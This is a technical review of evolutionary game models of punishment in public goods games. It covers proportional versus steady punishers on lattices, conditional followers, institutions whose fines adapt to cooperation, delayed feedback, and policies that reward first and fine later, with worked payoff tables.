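| Punishers and defectors | Each defector loses to steady punishers | Each defector loses to proportional punishers | Each steady punisher pays | Each proportional punisher pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
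| 1 and 4 | 0.25β | 0.06β | γ | 0.25γ |
| 2 and 3 | 0.5β | 0.25β | 0.75γ | 0.38γ |
| 3 and 2 | 0.75β | 0.56β | 0.5γ | 0.38γ |
| 4 and 1 | β | β | 0.25γ | 0.25γ |

Against a single defector the two are identical. As defectors become more numerous, the steady punisher's bill quadruples, while the proportional punisher's hardly moves.

Scaling down punishment helps a punisher when γd exceeds βP, by the same reasoning that showed when doubled fines help. With a fine of 0.58 and a cost of 0.9, this holds in groups with one, two or three punishers, the same groups in which the proportional rule cuts the fine. With a fine of 0.3 and a cost of 0.1, it holds only for a lone punisher, so the cuts in groups with two or three punishers do harm. The proportional rule should therefore win when the cost of punishing is high and lose when it is low.

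### Who survives at r = 3.8 and r = 3.5

The simulations support this. Szolnoki and Perc mapped which strategies survive for every combination of fine and cost at two synergy factors, one just above and one below 3.74, the value at which cooperators can survive unaided. They ran the simulations on lattices with sides of 400 to 3,200 for up to ten million steps. The table lists the surviving strategies in order as the fine rises at a fixed cost.

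| r | Cost γ | Survivors as the fine rises |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | 0.3 | pure cooperators and defectors → proportional punishers and defectors → steady punishers and defectors → steady punishers |
| 3.8 | 0.48 | pure cooperators and defectors → proportional punishers and defectors → steady punishers |
| 3.8 | 0.6 | pure cooperators and defectors → proportional punishers and defectors → proportional punishers |
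| 3.5 | 0.4 | defectors → proportional punishers and defectors → steady punishers and defectors → steady punishers |
| 3.5 | 0.56 | defectors → proportional punishers and defectors → steady punishers |
| 3.5 | 0.7 | defectors → proportional punishers and defectors → proportional punishers |

(The cost in the second row is 0.48 in the text of the paper and 0.45 in a figure caption.)

At r = 3.8, when proportional punishers are present, punishers displace pure cooperators at a smaller fine than steady punishers need when they are the only punishers. Proportional punishers therefore make punishment effective over a range of fines where it has no effect without them.

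The diagrams also have a point where the line of sudden transitions, at which steady punishers replace proportional ones, meets the line along which the last defectors gradually disappear. Szolnoki and Perc conjecture that this is a tricritical point, where a discontinuous transition becomes continuous. It lies at about β = 0.42 and γ = 0.56 for r = 3.8, and at about β = 0.53 and γ = 0.63 for r = 3.5. At higher costs, steady punishers cannot survive alongside proportional ones while defectors remain.

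At high fines, defectors die out early. Both kinds of punisher then earn the same, and random copying determines which kind takes over. It is usually the one that was more common when the last defector disappeared, so proportional punishers usually win at high punishment costs and steady punishers at low ones.

The results in the middle rows of the table were the hardest to establish. Steady punishers sometimes needed more than a million steps to win on a lattice with a side of 1,600, and on a small lattice they can die out by chance before they win.

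### Indirect territorial competition

Steady and proportional punishers never coexist stably while defectors survive, although they seldom compete directly. They earn the same among themselves, so random copying sorts a mixed patch into clusters of one kind, and defectors fill the space between the clusters. Each kind then competes only with defectors, and can take from them the land that the other kind has lost. Szolnoki and Perc call this indirect territorial competition. Helbing and colleagues had described it in 2010 for pure cooperators and steady punishers, and it is how steady punishers eliminate second-order free-riders on a lattice.

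This kind of competition makes transitions sudden. Suppose that two kinds of punisher could each coexist stably with defectors if the other were absent. If one takes territory from defectors even slightly faster, it eventually displaces the other. When a rising fine reverses this small advantage, one kind replaces the other completely, though the number of defectors may hardly change.

At r = 3.5, by contrast, pure cooperators cannot survive. The first punishers to survive therefore do not have to displace them, and the punishers' share rises gradually from zero.

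One test run, with r = 3.5, β = 0.37 and γ = 0.4, started with a mixed patch of steady and proportional punishers surrounded by defectors. The two types had begun to separate after 100 steps and formed distinct islands after 1,000. Steady punishers could have coexisted with defectors indefinitely at these values, but the proportional punishers slowly crowded them out without needing to invade them.

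Szolnoki and Perc's earlier study of adaptive rewards also found a sudden transition of this kind, in which cooperators who reward others replace pure cooperators. A later review by Perc and colleagues lists further cases, including punishers who pay into a common fund. Szolnoki and Perc believe that indirect competition always leads to discontinuous transitions, while the review calls it a common source of them.

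The more cautious wording is safer because the argument holds only if the rivals separate and defectors last long enough to determine which one wins. Where defectors vanish quickly, inferior punishers can survive, as Chen and colleagues found for cooperators who punish with different probabilities. At r = 1.7, steady punishers and pure cooperators can persist together in a rock-paper-scissors cycle with defectors.

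### Why cracks do not ruin proportional punishers

Szolnoki and Perc also placed a patch of each kind of punisher in separate corners of a 200 × 200 lattice full of defectors, at r = 3.5, β = 0.58 and γ = 0.9. Defectors never became established inside the patch of steady punishers, but the patch shrank from its edges until it disappeared. Narrow cracks of defectors formed in the patch of proportional punishers, but it still spread until punishers and defectors reached a stable mixture across the lattice.

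The payoffs explain the cracks. Under either rule, a lone defector among punishers incurs the full fine β in each group. When a second defector joins a group, each defector's fine there falls by 25% under steady punishment but by 44% under the proportional rule, so proportional punishers are worse at stopping defection from spreading to the next site.

Szolnoki and Perc argue that the cracks protect the cluster because the public goods available to defectors drop sharply when they try to spread further. Payoffs on the lattice support this. In a crack one site wide, a defector has contributors on both sides, shares in 14 contributions over its five groups and receives 9.8 from the pools. If the crack widens to two rows, the same defector shares in only 8 contributions and receives 5.6. Before fines and costs, a contributor earns 8.3 beside the narrow crack and 7.6 beside the wider one. Defectors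 therefore do better than neighbouring contributors when the crack is narrow and worse when it is wide, so cracks tend to stay narrow.

However, that drop is just as large for steady punishers, so it explains why cracks are not fatal but not why the punishers that allow them win. The next table compares incomes at several places on the lattice, using this run's values. Each entry is a contributor's income minus that of the defector beside it, when all nearby contributors follow the same strategy.

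| Place | Nobody fines | Steady punishers | Proportional punishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer edge, straight | 2.70 | 2.14 | 2.49 |
| Outer edge, corner | −1.50 | −2.30 | −1.54 |
| Next to a lone defector inside the patch | −2.90 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| In front of the tip of a crack | −1.50 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Beside a crack one site wide | −1.50 | −0.82 | −0.92 |
| Beside a crack two sites wide | 2.00 | 1.59 | 1.83 |

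Steady punishers do better at the tip of a crack and beside a narrow one, which fits the lack of defectors inside their patches. Proportional punishers do better at the outer edge, especially at corners, where steady fines leave punishers considerably worse off than no fines would. A patch can survive with a few defectors inside it, but not if its edge keeps retreating. The proportional rule wins here because it saves money at the edge, although that saving also allows cracks to form.

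Which type of punisher does better depends on the ratio of the cost γ to the fine β. By the same arithmetic, proportional punishers do better at outer corners once γ exceeds half of β, and on straight edges once it exceeds three quarters of β. Steady punishers do better beside narrow cracks until γ is twice β. The overall switch should lie somewhere between these values, and the two tricritical points, where γ is 1.3 and 1.2 times β, fall in that range.

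### Cooperation per unit of cost

Szolnoki and Perc compared the efficiency of steady and proportional punishers in two simpler games at r = 3.5 and γ = 0.4, each with only one type of punisher. They measured efficiency as the share of cooperating players divided by the average cost of punishment needed to maintain that share.

Proportional punishers became established at a smaller fine than steady punishers did. As the fine rose, steady punishers soon produced a larger share of cooperators, but proportional punishers still achieved more cooperation per unit of cost, except where the cost of punishing was very low relative to the fine.

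This measure favours rules that sustain a few cooperators at low cost. Suppose that 30% of players cooperate at an average cost of 0.1 under one rule, and 90% cooperate at an average cost of 0.4 under another. The first rule scores 3 and the second 2.25. But at r = 3.5, the average player gains 3.75 from the pools under the first rule and 11.25 under the second, a difference of 7.5 that far exceeds the extra 0.3 spent on punishment. The measure also leaves out the income that defectors lose in fines.

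Incomes at the edges of clusters explain why proportional punishers beat steady ones at low fines better than the difference in efficiency that Szolnoki and Perc use. Players copy neighbours who earn more, and no player responds to efficiency, which is a ratio calculated for the whole lattice.

They also conclude that under realistic conditions, when punishment has a noticeable cost, it "always makes more sense to punish conditionally". Their diagrams contradict this, because steady punishers still win just below the tricritical point at r = 3.8, even though each unit of fine costs them about 1.3 units. The conclusion holds above that cost, and at lower fines.

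### Splitting the bill

Under the proportional rule, punishers impose larger fines when others also punish, but each unit of fine still costs the same. Real punishers may be able to share that cost, as they do in the model of Chen, Szolnoki and Perc (2014), *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment*. Each defector in a group with at least one punisher loses a fixed fine, however many punishers there are, and the punishers divide a cost equal to the total of the fines. A lone punisher facing four defectors pays four times the fine, whereas each of four punishers facing one defector pays a quarter of it.

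In this model, cooperators won when they punished half of the time but lost when they always punished, so sharing the cost of punishment was not enough. They did not need to punish at random, since cooperators who punished one round and not the next also won. They lost when the same half of them always punished, because punishers and non-punishers then formed separate clusters, and defectors could beat either type alone.

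For a population in which every cooperator always punishes, Chen and colleagues estimated the fine above which punishers lose their advantage at the front, because the cost rises along with the fine. Their formula is

(24/5)(3r/2 − 5).

Defectors won the simulation at r = 4 with a fine of 2, although the formula gives 4.8 at that r, which should make the fine safe. The formula is based on the two most likely moves at a tidy border, and real borders are evidently worse for punishers. In a well-mixed population, sharing the duty to punish at random creates two stable outcomes, full cooperation and full defection, and cooperators always need to start as more than half of the population to win.

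### Followers who wait for a lead

Huang, Chen and Wang (2018), in *Conditional punishment is a double-edged sword in promoting cooperation*, combined shared costs with a threshold. Their model has defectors, pure cooperators, steady punishers and a fourth type of player, who contributes and watches the others but punishes only if the group contains at least H steady punishers. Huang and colleagues call these players conditional punishers and compare them to bystanders at a robbery who step in once the police have done so. Here they are called followers, to distinguish them from proportional punishers.

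Let a be the number of players who actually punish in a group, which is the number of steady punishers plus, if there are at least H of those, the number of followers. With N contributors and d defectors, the payoffs are

- rN/5 − 1 for a pure cooperator,
- rN/5 − 1 − γd/a for a steady punisher,
- rN/5 − 1 − 0.05 for a follower who waits, and γd/a less for one who punishes,
- rN/5 − βa for a defector.

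Followers pay 0.05 in every group as the cost of watching. Fines and costs apply per defector and are not divided by four. Each additional punisher takes another β from each defector, while the total cost of punishing that defector stays at γ and is shared among more players. Adding one more punisher is therefore very valuable.

Whether that happens depends on the threshold. An example is a group with one steady punisher, two followers and two defectors, at r = 3, β = 1 and γ = 0.7.

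| Player | Income if H = 1 | Income if H = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady punisher | 0.33 | −0.60 |
| Each follower | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| Each defector | −1.20 | 0.80 |

With H = 1, the steady punisher prompts both followers to punish, and the defectors earn far less than anyone else. With H = 3, the followers don't punish, so the steady punisher bears the full cost of punishment and earns the least, while the followers are in effect second-order free-riders.

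In groups of five, followers with a threshold of H = 3 can punish only when the group consists of three steady punishers, one follower and one defector. The defector already loses 3 to the steady punishers, so the follower's help is hardly needed. If all four strategies are equally common, a follower with H = 1 punishes in 43% of its groups, and one with H = 3 in fewer than 2%.

### What followers change in a well-mixed population

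Huang and colleagues first studied an infinite well-mixed population with replicator equations, under which a strategy's share grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. With or without followers, either everybody ends up defecting, or defectors disappear and pure cooperators and steady punishers remain. Followers change the set of starting mixtures that lead to cooperation, known as its basin of attraction.

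This basin covers 62.3% of all possible starting mixtures when H = 1, 44.0% when H = 3, and 51.5% without followers. Huang and colleagues conclude that conditional punishment promotes cooperation if followers are easy to recruit and inhibits it if they are not.

The three percentages measure different things, however. Without followers, the possible mixtures of three strategies form a triangle, and 51.5% is a share of its area. With followers, the mixtures of four strategies form a tetrahedron, and the other two figures are shares of its volume. Adding followers therefore lowers the average starting shares of steady punishers and pure cooperators from one third each to one quarter each. Adding any fourth strategy changes the percentage, even one that behaves exactly like one of the other three.

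One can work out how large this effect is by splitting an existing strategy into two identical halves and solving the same equations again.

| Fourth strategy | Starting mixtures that lead to cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 51.5% |
| A second, identical kind of pure cooperator | about 40% |
| Followers with H = 3 | 44.0% |
| Followers with H = 1 | 62.3% |
| A second, identical kind of steady punisher | almost 80% |

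Relabeling half of the pure cooperators would thus lower the figure by more than followers with H = 3 do. The supposed harm from these followers is no greater than that from extra pure cooperators, which they closely resemble. Followers with H = 1 fall about halfway between players who never punish and players who always do, which makes sense for players who punish only when someone else does. This shows that a low threshold makes followers useful, but not that they do more good than additional steady punishers would.

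The figures are also less exact than their decimals suggest. Huang and colleagues gave the basin without followers as 51.5% when the cost of watching was 0.05, but as 48.4% when it was 0.6. Nobody watches in that case, so the two numbers should be the same. The error of about three percentage points is a large part of the 7.5-point difference between the case without followers and the case with H = 3.

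In the same test, raising the cost of monitoring shrank the cooperative basin when the threshold H was 1, because it removed useful helpers, and enlarged it when H was 3, because it removed free-riders.

Followers die out in both cases, even where they help. Once defectors have gone, watching brings followers no benefit and still lowers their payoff by 0.05 in every group, so pure cooperators and steady punishers do better. Followers with H = 1 help a population get past the early stage in which defectors have the advantage, but they then disappear and can't help if defectors return.

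The mix of pure cooperators and steady punishers they leave behind is not secure either, because the shares of the two drift. At r = 3 and β = 1, defectors can spread again as soon as fewer than 10% of players punish. Huang and colleagues simulated 100 players with occasional random changes of strategy, and cooperation always broke down eventually. It lasted longer with followers at H = 1 than without them, and hardly appeared at H = 3. Their formulas for very strong imitation and rare random changes predict that defectors take over whatever the threshold is.

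### The lattice runs

Huang and colleagues then simulated the model on a 100 × 100 lattice at r = 2, with β = 1, γ = 0.8 and the usual noise. They averaged 30 runs for each case.

| | Pure cooperators | Steady punishers | Followers | Defectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No followers | 0 | 0.33 | – | 0.67 |
| H = 1 | survive | survive | 0 | 0 |
| H = 3 | 0 | about 0.15 | 0 | about 0.85 |

The figures in the first row are probably averages over runs that ended with only punishers or only defectors, rather than a stable mixture of the two. In the snapshots of a single run without followers, defectors took over the whole lattice, and Huang and colleagues describe this as the final state. The average of 0.33 is consistent with that outcome only if punishers took over in other runs. This suggests that punishers won about 10 of the 30 runs and defectors won the rest. For H = 3, an average of about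 0.15 would then mean that punishers won four or five runs.

On this reading, the evidence that followers help when H = 1 is much stronger than the evidence that they do harm when H = 3. With H = 1, defectors died out in all the runs, compared with about a third without followers, a difference too large to be explained by chance. The evidence of harm is 10 wins without followers against four or five with H = 3. If the true chances of winning were equal, a gap at least that wide would still appear in about one in eight comparisons if H = 3 had four wins, and about one in four if it had five.

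The size of the lattice matters even more. At these values, steady punishers earn 2.6 more than the defectors opposite them on a straight border, and 1.9 more at a corner. A cluster of punishers that survives the initial spread of defectors should therefore keep growing until it fills the lattice. Punishers should lose only if no such cluster survives, which is less likely on a larger lattice.

If clusters survive independently of one another, defectors' chance of winning without followers falls from 67% on a lattice of side 100 to about 20% at side 200 and well below 1% at side 400. With H = 3, it falls from 85% at side 100 to about 7% at side 400 and almost zero at side 800. Cooperation would then win in all three cases on a large enough lattice, and the threshold would affect only how long a surviving cluster takes to fill it. A few runs on a larger lattice would show whether this is right.

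The starting shares also favour H = 1. Adding followers cuts the defectors' starting share from a third of the lattice to a quarter and raises the share of players able to punish from a third to a half. A fair control would keep the four equal starting shares but replace the followers with pure cooperators in one set of runs and with players who always punish in another.

### Who counts towards the threshold

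Huang and colleagues report the same double-edged effect under other rules for the cost of punishment. Cooperation also survived in a variant in which punished defectors take revenge on the whole group. This revenge is milder than in the situation McCabe studied, where defectors can organise attacks on cooperators in advance.

The threshold in Huang and colleagues' model counts only steady punishers, so four followers in a group with one defector punish nobody, whatever the value of H. In the model of Boyd and his co-authors, four players willing to punish would see each other's signals and act together at any quorum up to τ = 3. Proportional punishers do not need signals, because each always fines a little and so counts towards the others' fines. Four of them facing one defector fine it at the full rate.

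A high threshold is therefore harmful mainly when followers cannot tell how many others are willing to punish. Huang and colleagues could test this by having followers give up payoff to signal their willingness, as Boyd's punishers do, instead of the 0.05 they already give up to watch. With H = 3, a group of one steady punisher, two followers and two defectors would then have the three willing punishers it needs, and the steady punisher would no longer have to punish alone.

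## Punishment strength that follows cooperation in the whole population

A punisher on the lattice has information only about its neighbours. A tax office or city council instead knows the compliance rate for a whole country or city, but not who lives next to whom, and it tightens or relaxes enforcement for everybody at once. Models of such institutions usually drop the lattice and treat punishment as a single number that rises and falls with the share of cooperators in a well-mixed population, so a pair of equations can replace the simulation.

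### A fine that rises when defectors are common

*Adaptive Punishment in Social Dilemmas* (Ke, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives a compact example. Players meet in pairs and either cooperate or defect. An institution punishes with an intensity y between 0 and 1, and a player's income in one meeting is as follows.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 1 | S + ηyT |
| Defector | (1 − y)T | 0 |

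Here T is the temptation, the income of an unpunished defector who meets a cooperator, and S is what that cooperator earns without help. In the notation used so far, the fine β is yT and the cost γ is zero, because no player pays for punishing. (Ke and colleagues use the letter β for the intensity y.)

Let x be the share of cooperators. Cooperators then earn more than defectors by

x[1 − (1 − y)T] + (1 − x)(S + ηyT),

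and the two quantities change together:

- dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (the cooperators' lead),
- dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − x − θx).

The first line is the replicator equation. In the second, defectors raise the intensity and cooperators lower it, and θ is the strength of the cooperators' effect relative to the defectors'. The factor y(1 − y) keeps the intensity between 0 and 1 and makes it slow to move away from either end.

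The intensity stops changing when 1 − x equals θx, so any mixed equilibrium must have

x* = 1/(1 + θ).

This formula does not include the temptation T or the severity of the fine. They affect only how much punishment the institution needs to hold cooperation at x*, and whether the population settles there at all. With θ = 1, half the players cooperate. Full cooperation is stable only if T is below 1, when defecting against a cooperator brings no gain even without a fine. For any larger T, punishment weakens as defectors become rare, so defection spreads again.

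An institution that wants more cooperation should therefore relax punishment more slowly. With T = 2, S = −0.6 and η = 0.8, lowering θ from 1 to 0.25 raises the equilibrium share of cooperators from 50% to 80%, while the punishment intensity needed rises only from 0.44 to 0.48.

### What alignment does in the payoffs

The payoffs suggest that η, when positive, is a rate of compensation for exploited cooperators. A defector who exploits a cooperator loses yT whatever the value of η. The exploited cooperator receives the whole fine at η = 1 and nothing at η = 0, and also loses income when η is negative. Ke and colleagues instead call η the alignment of sanctions, meaning the extent to which enforcement correctly targets defectors.

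This explains an odd result at weak alignment. Ke and colleagues ran four cases with T = 2, S = −0.6 and θ = 1.

| η | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | Everybody defects under maximum punishment |
| 0.4 | Cooperation and punishment oscillate |
| 0.6 | Closed orbits, whose size depends on the starting point |
| 0.8 | Stable mix: half cooperate, at an intensity of 4/9 |

Maximum punishment can coexist with total defection because the fine is a portion of what a defector takes from a cooperator. Two defectors who meet take nothing from each other, so neither is fined. A lone cooperator among them earns −0.6 + 2η, which is −0.2 at η = 0.2, so nobody copies it. Cooperation can restart only if η exceeds 0.3, where compensation, rather than the fine, raises the lone cooperator's payoff above zero.

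Even in the stable mix at η = 0.8, both strategies earn only 0.56, whereas a population of cooperators would earn 1.

Negative values of η represent misdirected sanctions, such as penalties on a whole group, including its cooperators. Ke and colleagues tested them with T = 2 and S = 0.6, a game in which 37.5% of players would cooperate if nobody punished. At η = −0.8, full defection under maximum punishment becomes stable, since a lone cooperator earns 1 less than the defectors around it. At η = −0.4, the population ends in either full defection or a mix with half cooperating, depending on where it starts. At η = −0.2, it always reaches the mix. In this game, slightly misdirected punishment therefore still produces more cooperation than no punishment, but strongly misdirected punishment produces less.

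### A spiral instead of a limit cycle

At η = 0.4, the oscillation grows with every lap and gets ever closer to the four extreme states, in which everybody cooperates or everybody defects and punishment is at its minimum or maximum. Ke and colleagues describe it as a limit cycle, a closed loop that trajectories from either side approach, but the equations have no limit cycle at this value of η.

One can check this from the behaviour near these corners. A trajectory approaches each corner at one rate and leaves it at another. If approach is faster than departure, it leaves closer to the edge than it came in. Whether a whole lap ends nearer the edge depends on the product of the four ratios. In the order in which the population visits them, the corners at η = 0.4 give:

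| Corner | Approach | Departure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cooperate, full punishment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All cooperate, no punishment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All defect, no punishment | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| All defect, full punishment | 1 | 0.2 | 5 |

The product is 3, so the trajectory spirals outward. At η = 0.6 the last ratio falls to 1.67 and the product is exactly 1, so the orbits close. At η = 0.8 the product is 0.6, and trajectories move inward to the stable mix.

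Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016) had already proved the general result in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*. Their model describes a shared resource that cooperators restore and defectors deplete, but its equations are the same, with the state of the resource in place of 1 − y. When the mixed equilibrium is unstable and cooperation does better than defection in the depleted state, the oscillations converge to a heteroclinic cycle, a chain of paths from corner to corner, rather than a limit cycle. The payoffs at η = 0.4 meet these conditions.

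Every lap of a limit cycle takes the same time, but each lap of the spiral eventually takes about three times as long as the one before. The population then spends roughly half of each lap with almost everybody defecting under almost maximum punishment, and average cooperation never settles. In a finite population, the spiral would end quickly, because one of the two strategies would soon become so rare that it died out by chance.

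Weitz and colleagues also found that the speed of the feedback does not change the outcome. Likewise, if an institution adjusts its fines ten times faster by the same rule, the spiral occurs at the same values of η. Of the settings an institution might control here, only compensation stops the spiral, and changing θ does not.

*General non-linear imitation leads to limit cycles in eco-evolutionary dynamics* (Liu, Cao and Wu, 2022) replaces the replicator equation, where the rate of copying is proportional to the difference in income, with any copying rule whose rate rises with that difference. This changes neither the position nor the stability of the mixed equilibrium, but it makes a stable limit cycle possible. For Ke and colleagues' payoffs at η = 0.4, the condition for a cycle would require an income lead of 0.2 to cause faster copying than a lead of 0.6. No rule in the class satisfies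 that, so the theorem gives no limit cycle in this case.

It does give one in the same model at T = 1.3, S = −0.1 and η = 0.31, where both conditions hold for the imitation formula used on the lattice with K = 0.5. Large payoff advantages then have less effect than the replicator equation assumes, and the corners begin to repel. *Limit Cycles Analysis and Control of Evolutionary Game Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (2022) showed that random changes of strategy can also create stable limit cycles in resource models of this type. The oscillation Ke and colleagues describe is therefore possible, but not with the equations and parameter values they chose.

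### Acting on old figures

The institution in this model always knows the current share of cooperators, but real institutions work from older data, such as last year's tax returns or last quarter's inspection reports. Quetti, Civilini and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of such a delay in *Endogenous Feedback in Coevolutionary Games Reshapes the Stability of Cooperation*. In their model, payoffs shift between two games according to the share of cooperators some time τ earlier, so the incentives are not specifically fines.

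In the main example, cooperating is the better choice when nobody cooperates, and defecting becomes the better choice as cooperation spreads. An institution that helps cooperators while they are rare and relaxes when they are common would create such incentives. The equilibrium is 34% cooperators regardless of the delay. Without a delay, the population settles there, but beyond a critical delay of about 4.2 time units the equilibrium becomes unstable, and cooperation rises and falls in a limit cycle. Near this critical delay, one cycle lasts about 19 time units, more than four times the delay.

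The cause is overcorrection. The institution keeps supporting cooperators strongly after they have become common, because its figures date from when they were rare. By the time it reduces this support, cooperation has overshot, and the same lag then lets it fall too far. Delay therefore differs from slow adjustment. In Weitz and colleagues' equations, the incentives respond to the current state, and how quickly they do so does not affect stability. In Quetti and colleagues' equations, they respond to a past state, and beyond the critical delay the system cannot settle into a steady state.

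Delay does no such harm when incentives favour cooperation more as it spreads. The population then has no stable mix of cooperators and defectors for delay to upset, and it goes to full cooperation or full defection depending on its initial level of cooperation. The majority rule on the lattice, which doubles fines where contributors are common, has the same tendency.

Quetti and colleagues make the incentives depend on the share of cooperators raised to a power λ. With λ above 1, the incentives barely weaken until cooperation is widespread, and the stable mix of cooperators and defectors contains more cooperators, whereas with λ below 1 they weaken early and the mix contains fewer. Raising θ likewise lowers the share of cooperators in the model of Ke and colleagues. But a λ above 1 can also create two stable outcomes, so a population that starts with too few or too many cooperators may never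 reach the mix.

### Who runs the institution

Ke and colleagues assume an institution with unlimited funds and no motives of its own. Other models relax one or both assumptions. *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (2026) uses separate parameters for the two roles of η. The institution rewards players who cooperate with a defector, at its own expense, and fines those who defect against a cooperator. With the fine fixed, changing the reward alone can turn a steady state into oscillation. This agrees with the effect of compensation above, where raising η at a fixed fine turns the spiral into a stable mix.

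In *Emergence of Punishment in Social Dilemma with Environmental Feedback*, a second population decides whether to punish the players of a public goods game, and its members' incomes depend partly on how cooperative those players are. This dependence alone can lead punishment to emerge. Because the incentive to punish changes with the level of cooperation, the two populations can also cycle or settle in different states depending on where they start.

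*Coevolutionary dynamics of population and institutional rewards in public goods games* (Hua and Liu, 2023) applies the two-way coupling to rewards, so the size of the institution's rewards evolves along with the players' strategies. Hua and Liu had also applied adaptive feedback to altruistic punishment, in which the players themselves pay to fine defectors, so the second-order problem arises again.

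### Rewards first, fines later

In *First carrot, then stick*, Chen, Sasaki and colleagues (2015) modeled an institution with a fixed budget for each group, equal to the group size n times a per-head amount δ. They asked when the institution should reward cooperators and when it should fine defectors. The cooperators in the group share whatever the institution spends on rewards, and the defectors share whatever it spends on fines.

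The best policy is to spend the whole budget on rewards while cooperators are rare and on fines once they are common, with a sudden switch in between. This is because the budget is split among the players who are rewarded or fined. In a group of five with one cooperator, a reward gives that player 5δ, whereas a fine takes only 1.25δ from each of the four defectors. With four cooperators and one defector, a reward gives each cooperator 1.25δ and a fine takes 5δ from the defector. If rewards and fines are equally effective per unit spent, the switch comes at 50% cooperators. If fines are more effective, it comes at a lower share of cooperators. The switching point does not depend on the budget or the synergy factor.

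For groups of five in a well-mixed population at r = 2, where a defector gains 0.6 per round by not contributing, their formulas give the following minimum budgets per head.

| Policy | For cooperators to invade defectors | For full cooperation to resist a defector | For full cooperation from any start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fines only | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Rewards, then fines | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.31 |

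Rewards are good at starting cooperation, and fines are good at protecting it. The combined policy does both, and it needs about half the budget to guarantee full cooperation. It is weakest when it switches from rewards to fines, because cooperators and defectors are then equally common and the budget is spread thinly either way.

The combined policy was also the cheapest over time. After a single defector appeared in a cooperative population, restoring full cooperation with rewards cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much as with fines, because the institution had to pay nearly everybody. Fining one offender costs little, and the combined policy uses fines at that stage. It also saves money while cooperation is being established, when fines alone cost as much as rewards or slightly more.

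Chen, Sasaki and colleagues then moved the game to a 100 × 100 lattice and started it with a single cooperator. The institution now chose rewards or fines for each group of five according to that group's share of cooperators. At r = 2 and a budget of 0.22, rewards alone produced scattered islands of cooperators mixed with defectors, and never full cooperation. The combined policy first produced the same islands. Once some groups passed the threshold, the fines there turned the islands into solid clusters that grew until the defectors were gone. This budget is less than the 0.31 that guarantees success in the well-mixed population.

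With fines only, lattice structure reduced the range of budgets and synergy factors at which a single cooperator could take over. The combined policy kept its advantage with larger groups, other copying rules, and errors by players or the institution. It also outperformed a policy whose spending on rewards rose in proportion to the share of cooperators. Because that policy moves money from fines to rewards as cooperation spreads, the comparison does not test a gradual switch from rewards to fines, which is the direction the combined policy takes.

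Ke and colleagues' institution punishes hardest when nearly everybody defects, whereas the institution in *First carrot, then stick* spends nothing on fines at that point. The two results are more consistent than this difference suggests, because in both models a fine does little for a lone cooperator, and cooperation starts when that cooperator is paid a reward or compensation. An institution that could raise fines without limit and at no cost would still need the reward under Ke and colleagues' payoffs, but not under those of *First carrot, then stick*, where defectors lose income even if they have nobody to exploit.

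### Bonuses for everybody

An institution can also respond to cooperation without treating cooperators and defectors differently. In *Dynamic incentives and environmental feedback in public goods games*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave every group on a square lattice a bonus between 0 and 1. The bonus goes up by a small step when the group has more contributors than a threshold, goes down when it has fewer, and stays the same at the threshold. All five members receive it, including defectors.

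With no bonus, cooperators needed r = 3.75 to survive, in line with earlier lattice studies. A bonus that moved in steps of 0.1 let them survive at much lower r, and larger steps added little. More surprisingly, raising the threshold from 1 to 4 contributors increased cooperation. (A threshold of 5 switches the bonus off, because no group can exceed it.)

The effect of the threshold can be seen at a straight border where one front-row cooperator has just become a defector. When the threshold is 2, this defector belongs to four groups that earn the full bonus and the cooperator behind it belongs to five, so the bonus widens the cooperator's lead by only 1. When the threshold is 4, three of the defector's groups lose their bonus, while the cooperator belongs to three groups that keep theirs and do not include the defector, so the bonus widens the lead by 3. A high threshold thus gives the bonus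 mainly to players inside a cluster rather than to a defector at its edge.

This works only because players belong to different groups. If the institution gave everyone the same bonus, based on the share of cooperators in the whole population, it would change nothing, because players compare incomes and cooperators and defectors would gain equally.

### When the return responds and the fine does not

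Some models with punishment and feedback sound like adaptive punishment but are not. In Wang, Chen and Szolnoki (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics in state-feedback public goods games with peer punishment*, punishers charge a fixed fine at a fixed cost. What responds to cooperation is the synergy factor, which rises with the share of contributors, as in a business with economies of scale. Under global feedback it follows the share in the whole population, and under local feedback the share in the group:

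- global: r = r₀ + k × (share of contributors in the population),
- local: r = r₀ + k × (share of contributors in the group).

In a well-mixed population with groups of five, full contribution is stable if enough contributors punish. The formulas give the following minimum shares of punishers at k = 0.5 and a fine of 0.1 for each act of punishment.

| Baseline r₀ | No feedback | Global feedback | Local feedback |
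|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 75% | 50% | 30% |
| 4.3 | 35% | 10% | 0% |

Local feedback is stronger because a player's contribution changes the return in its own group. At r₀ = 4.3, a member of a fully cooperative group earns 3.80 by contributing. If that player stops contributing, the return falls from 4.8 to 4.7 and the player earns 3.76. Under global feedback, one player's choice barely changes the population's average, so the return stays at 4.8 and a defector earns 3.84. Cooperation under global feedback still depends on punishers.

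Wang and colleagues conclude that feedback eases the second-order problem. It does so mainly by making punishment less necessary. Punishers still earn less than pure cooperators whenever they meet a defector, and full defection remains stable in every case the model allows.

*Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*, a follow-up by the same group, shows that the shape of the response does not always matter. In a finite population where income has little influence on copying and random changes of strategy are rare, the long-run share of cooperators in a game without punishers depends only on the return in a group where everybody cooperates. For groups of five in a population of 100, that return must exceed 5.2 for cooperators to be favoured, whether it grows steadily with each contributor or jumps at a threshold. With punishers in the game, only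 the returns in all-cooperator and all-punisher groups matter. This result does not carry over to the lattices discussed so far, where players respond strongly to income and thresholds clearly change the outcome.

### What a population-wide figure leaves out

The overall share of cooperators does not show where they are. Suppose half the players on a lattice cooperate at r = 2.8. If they fill one side of it, with straight borders, clustering already lets the cooperators in the front row earn more than the defectors opposite. If they are scattered at random, a cooperator earns 2.2 less than a defector on average. An institution that tracks only the overall share sets the same fine in both cases, because the share is 50% in each.

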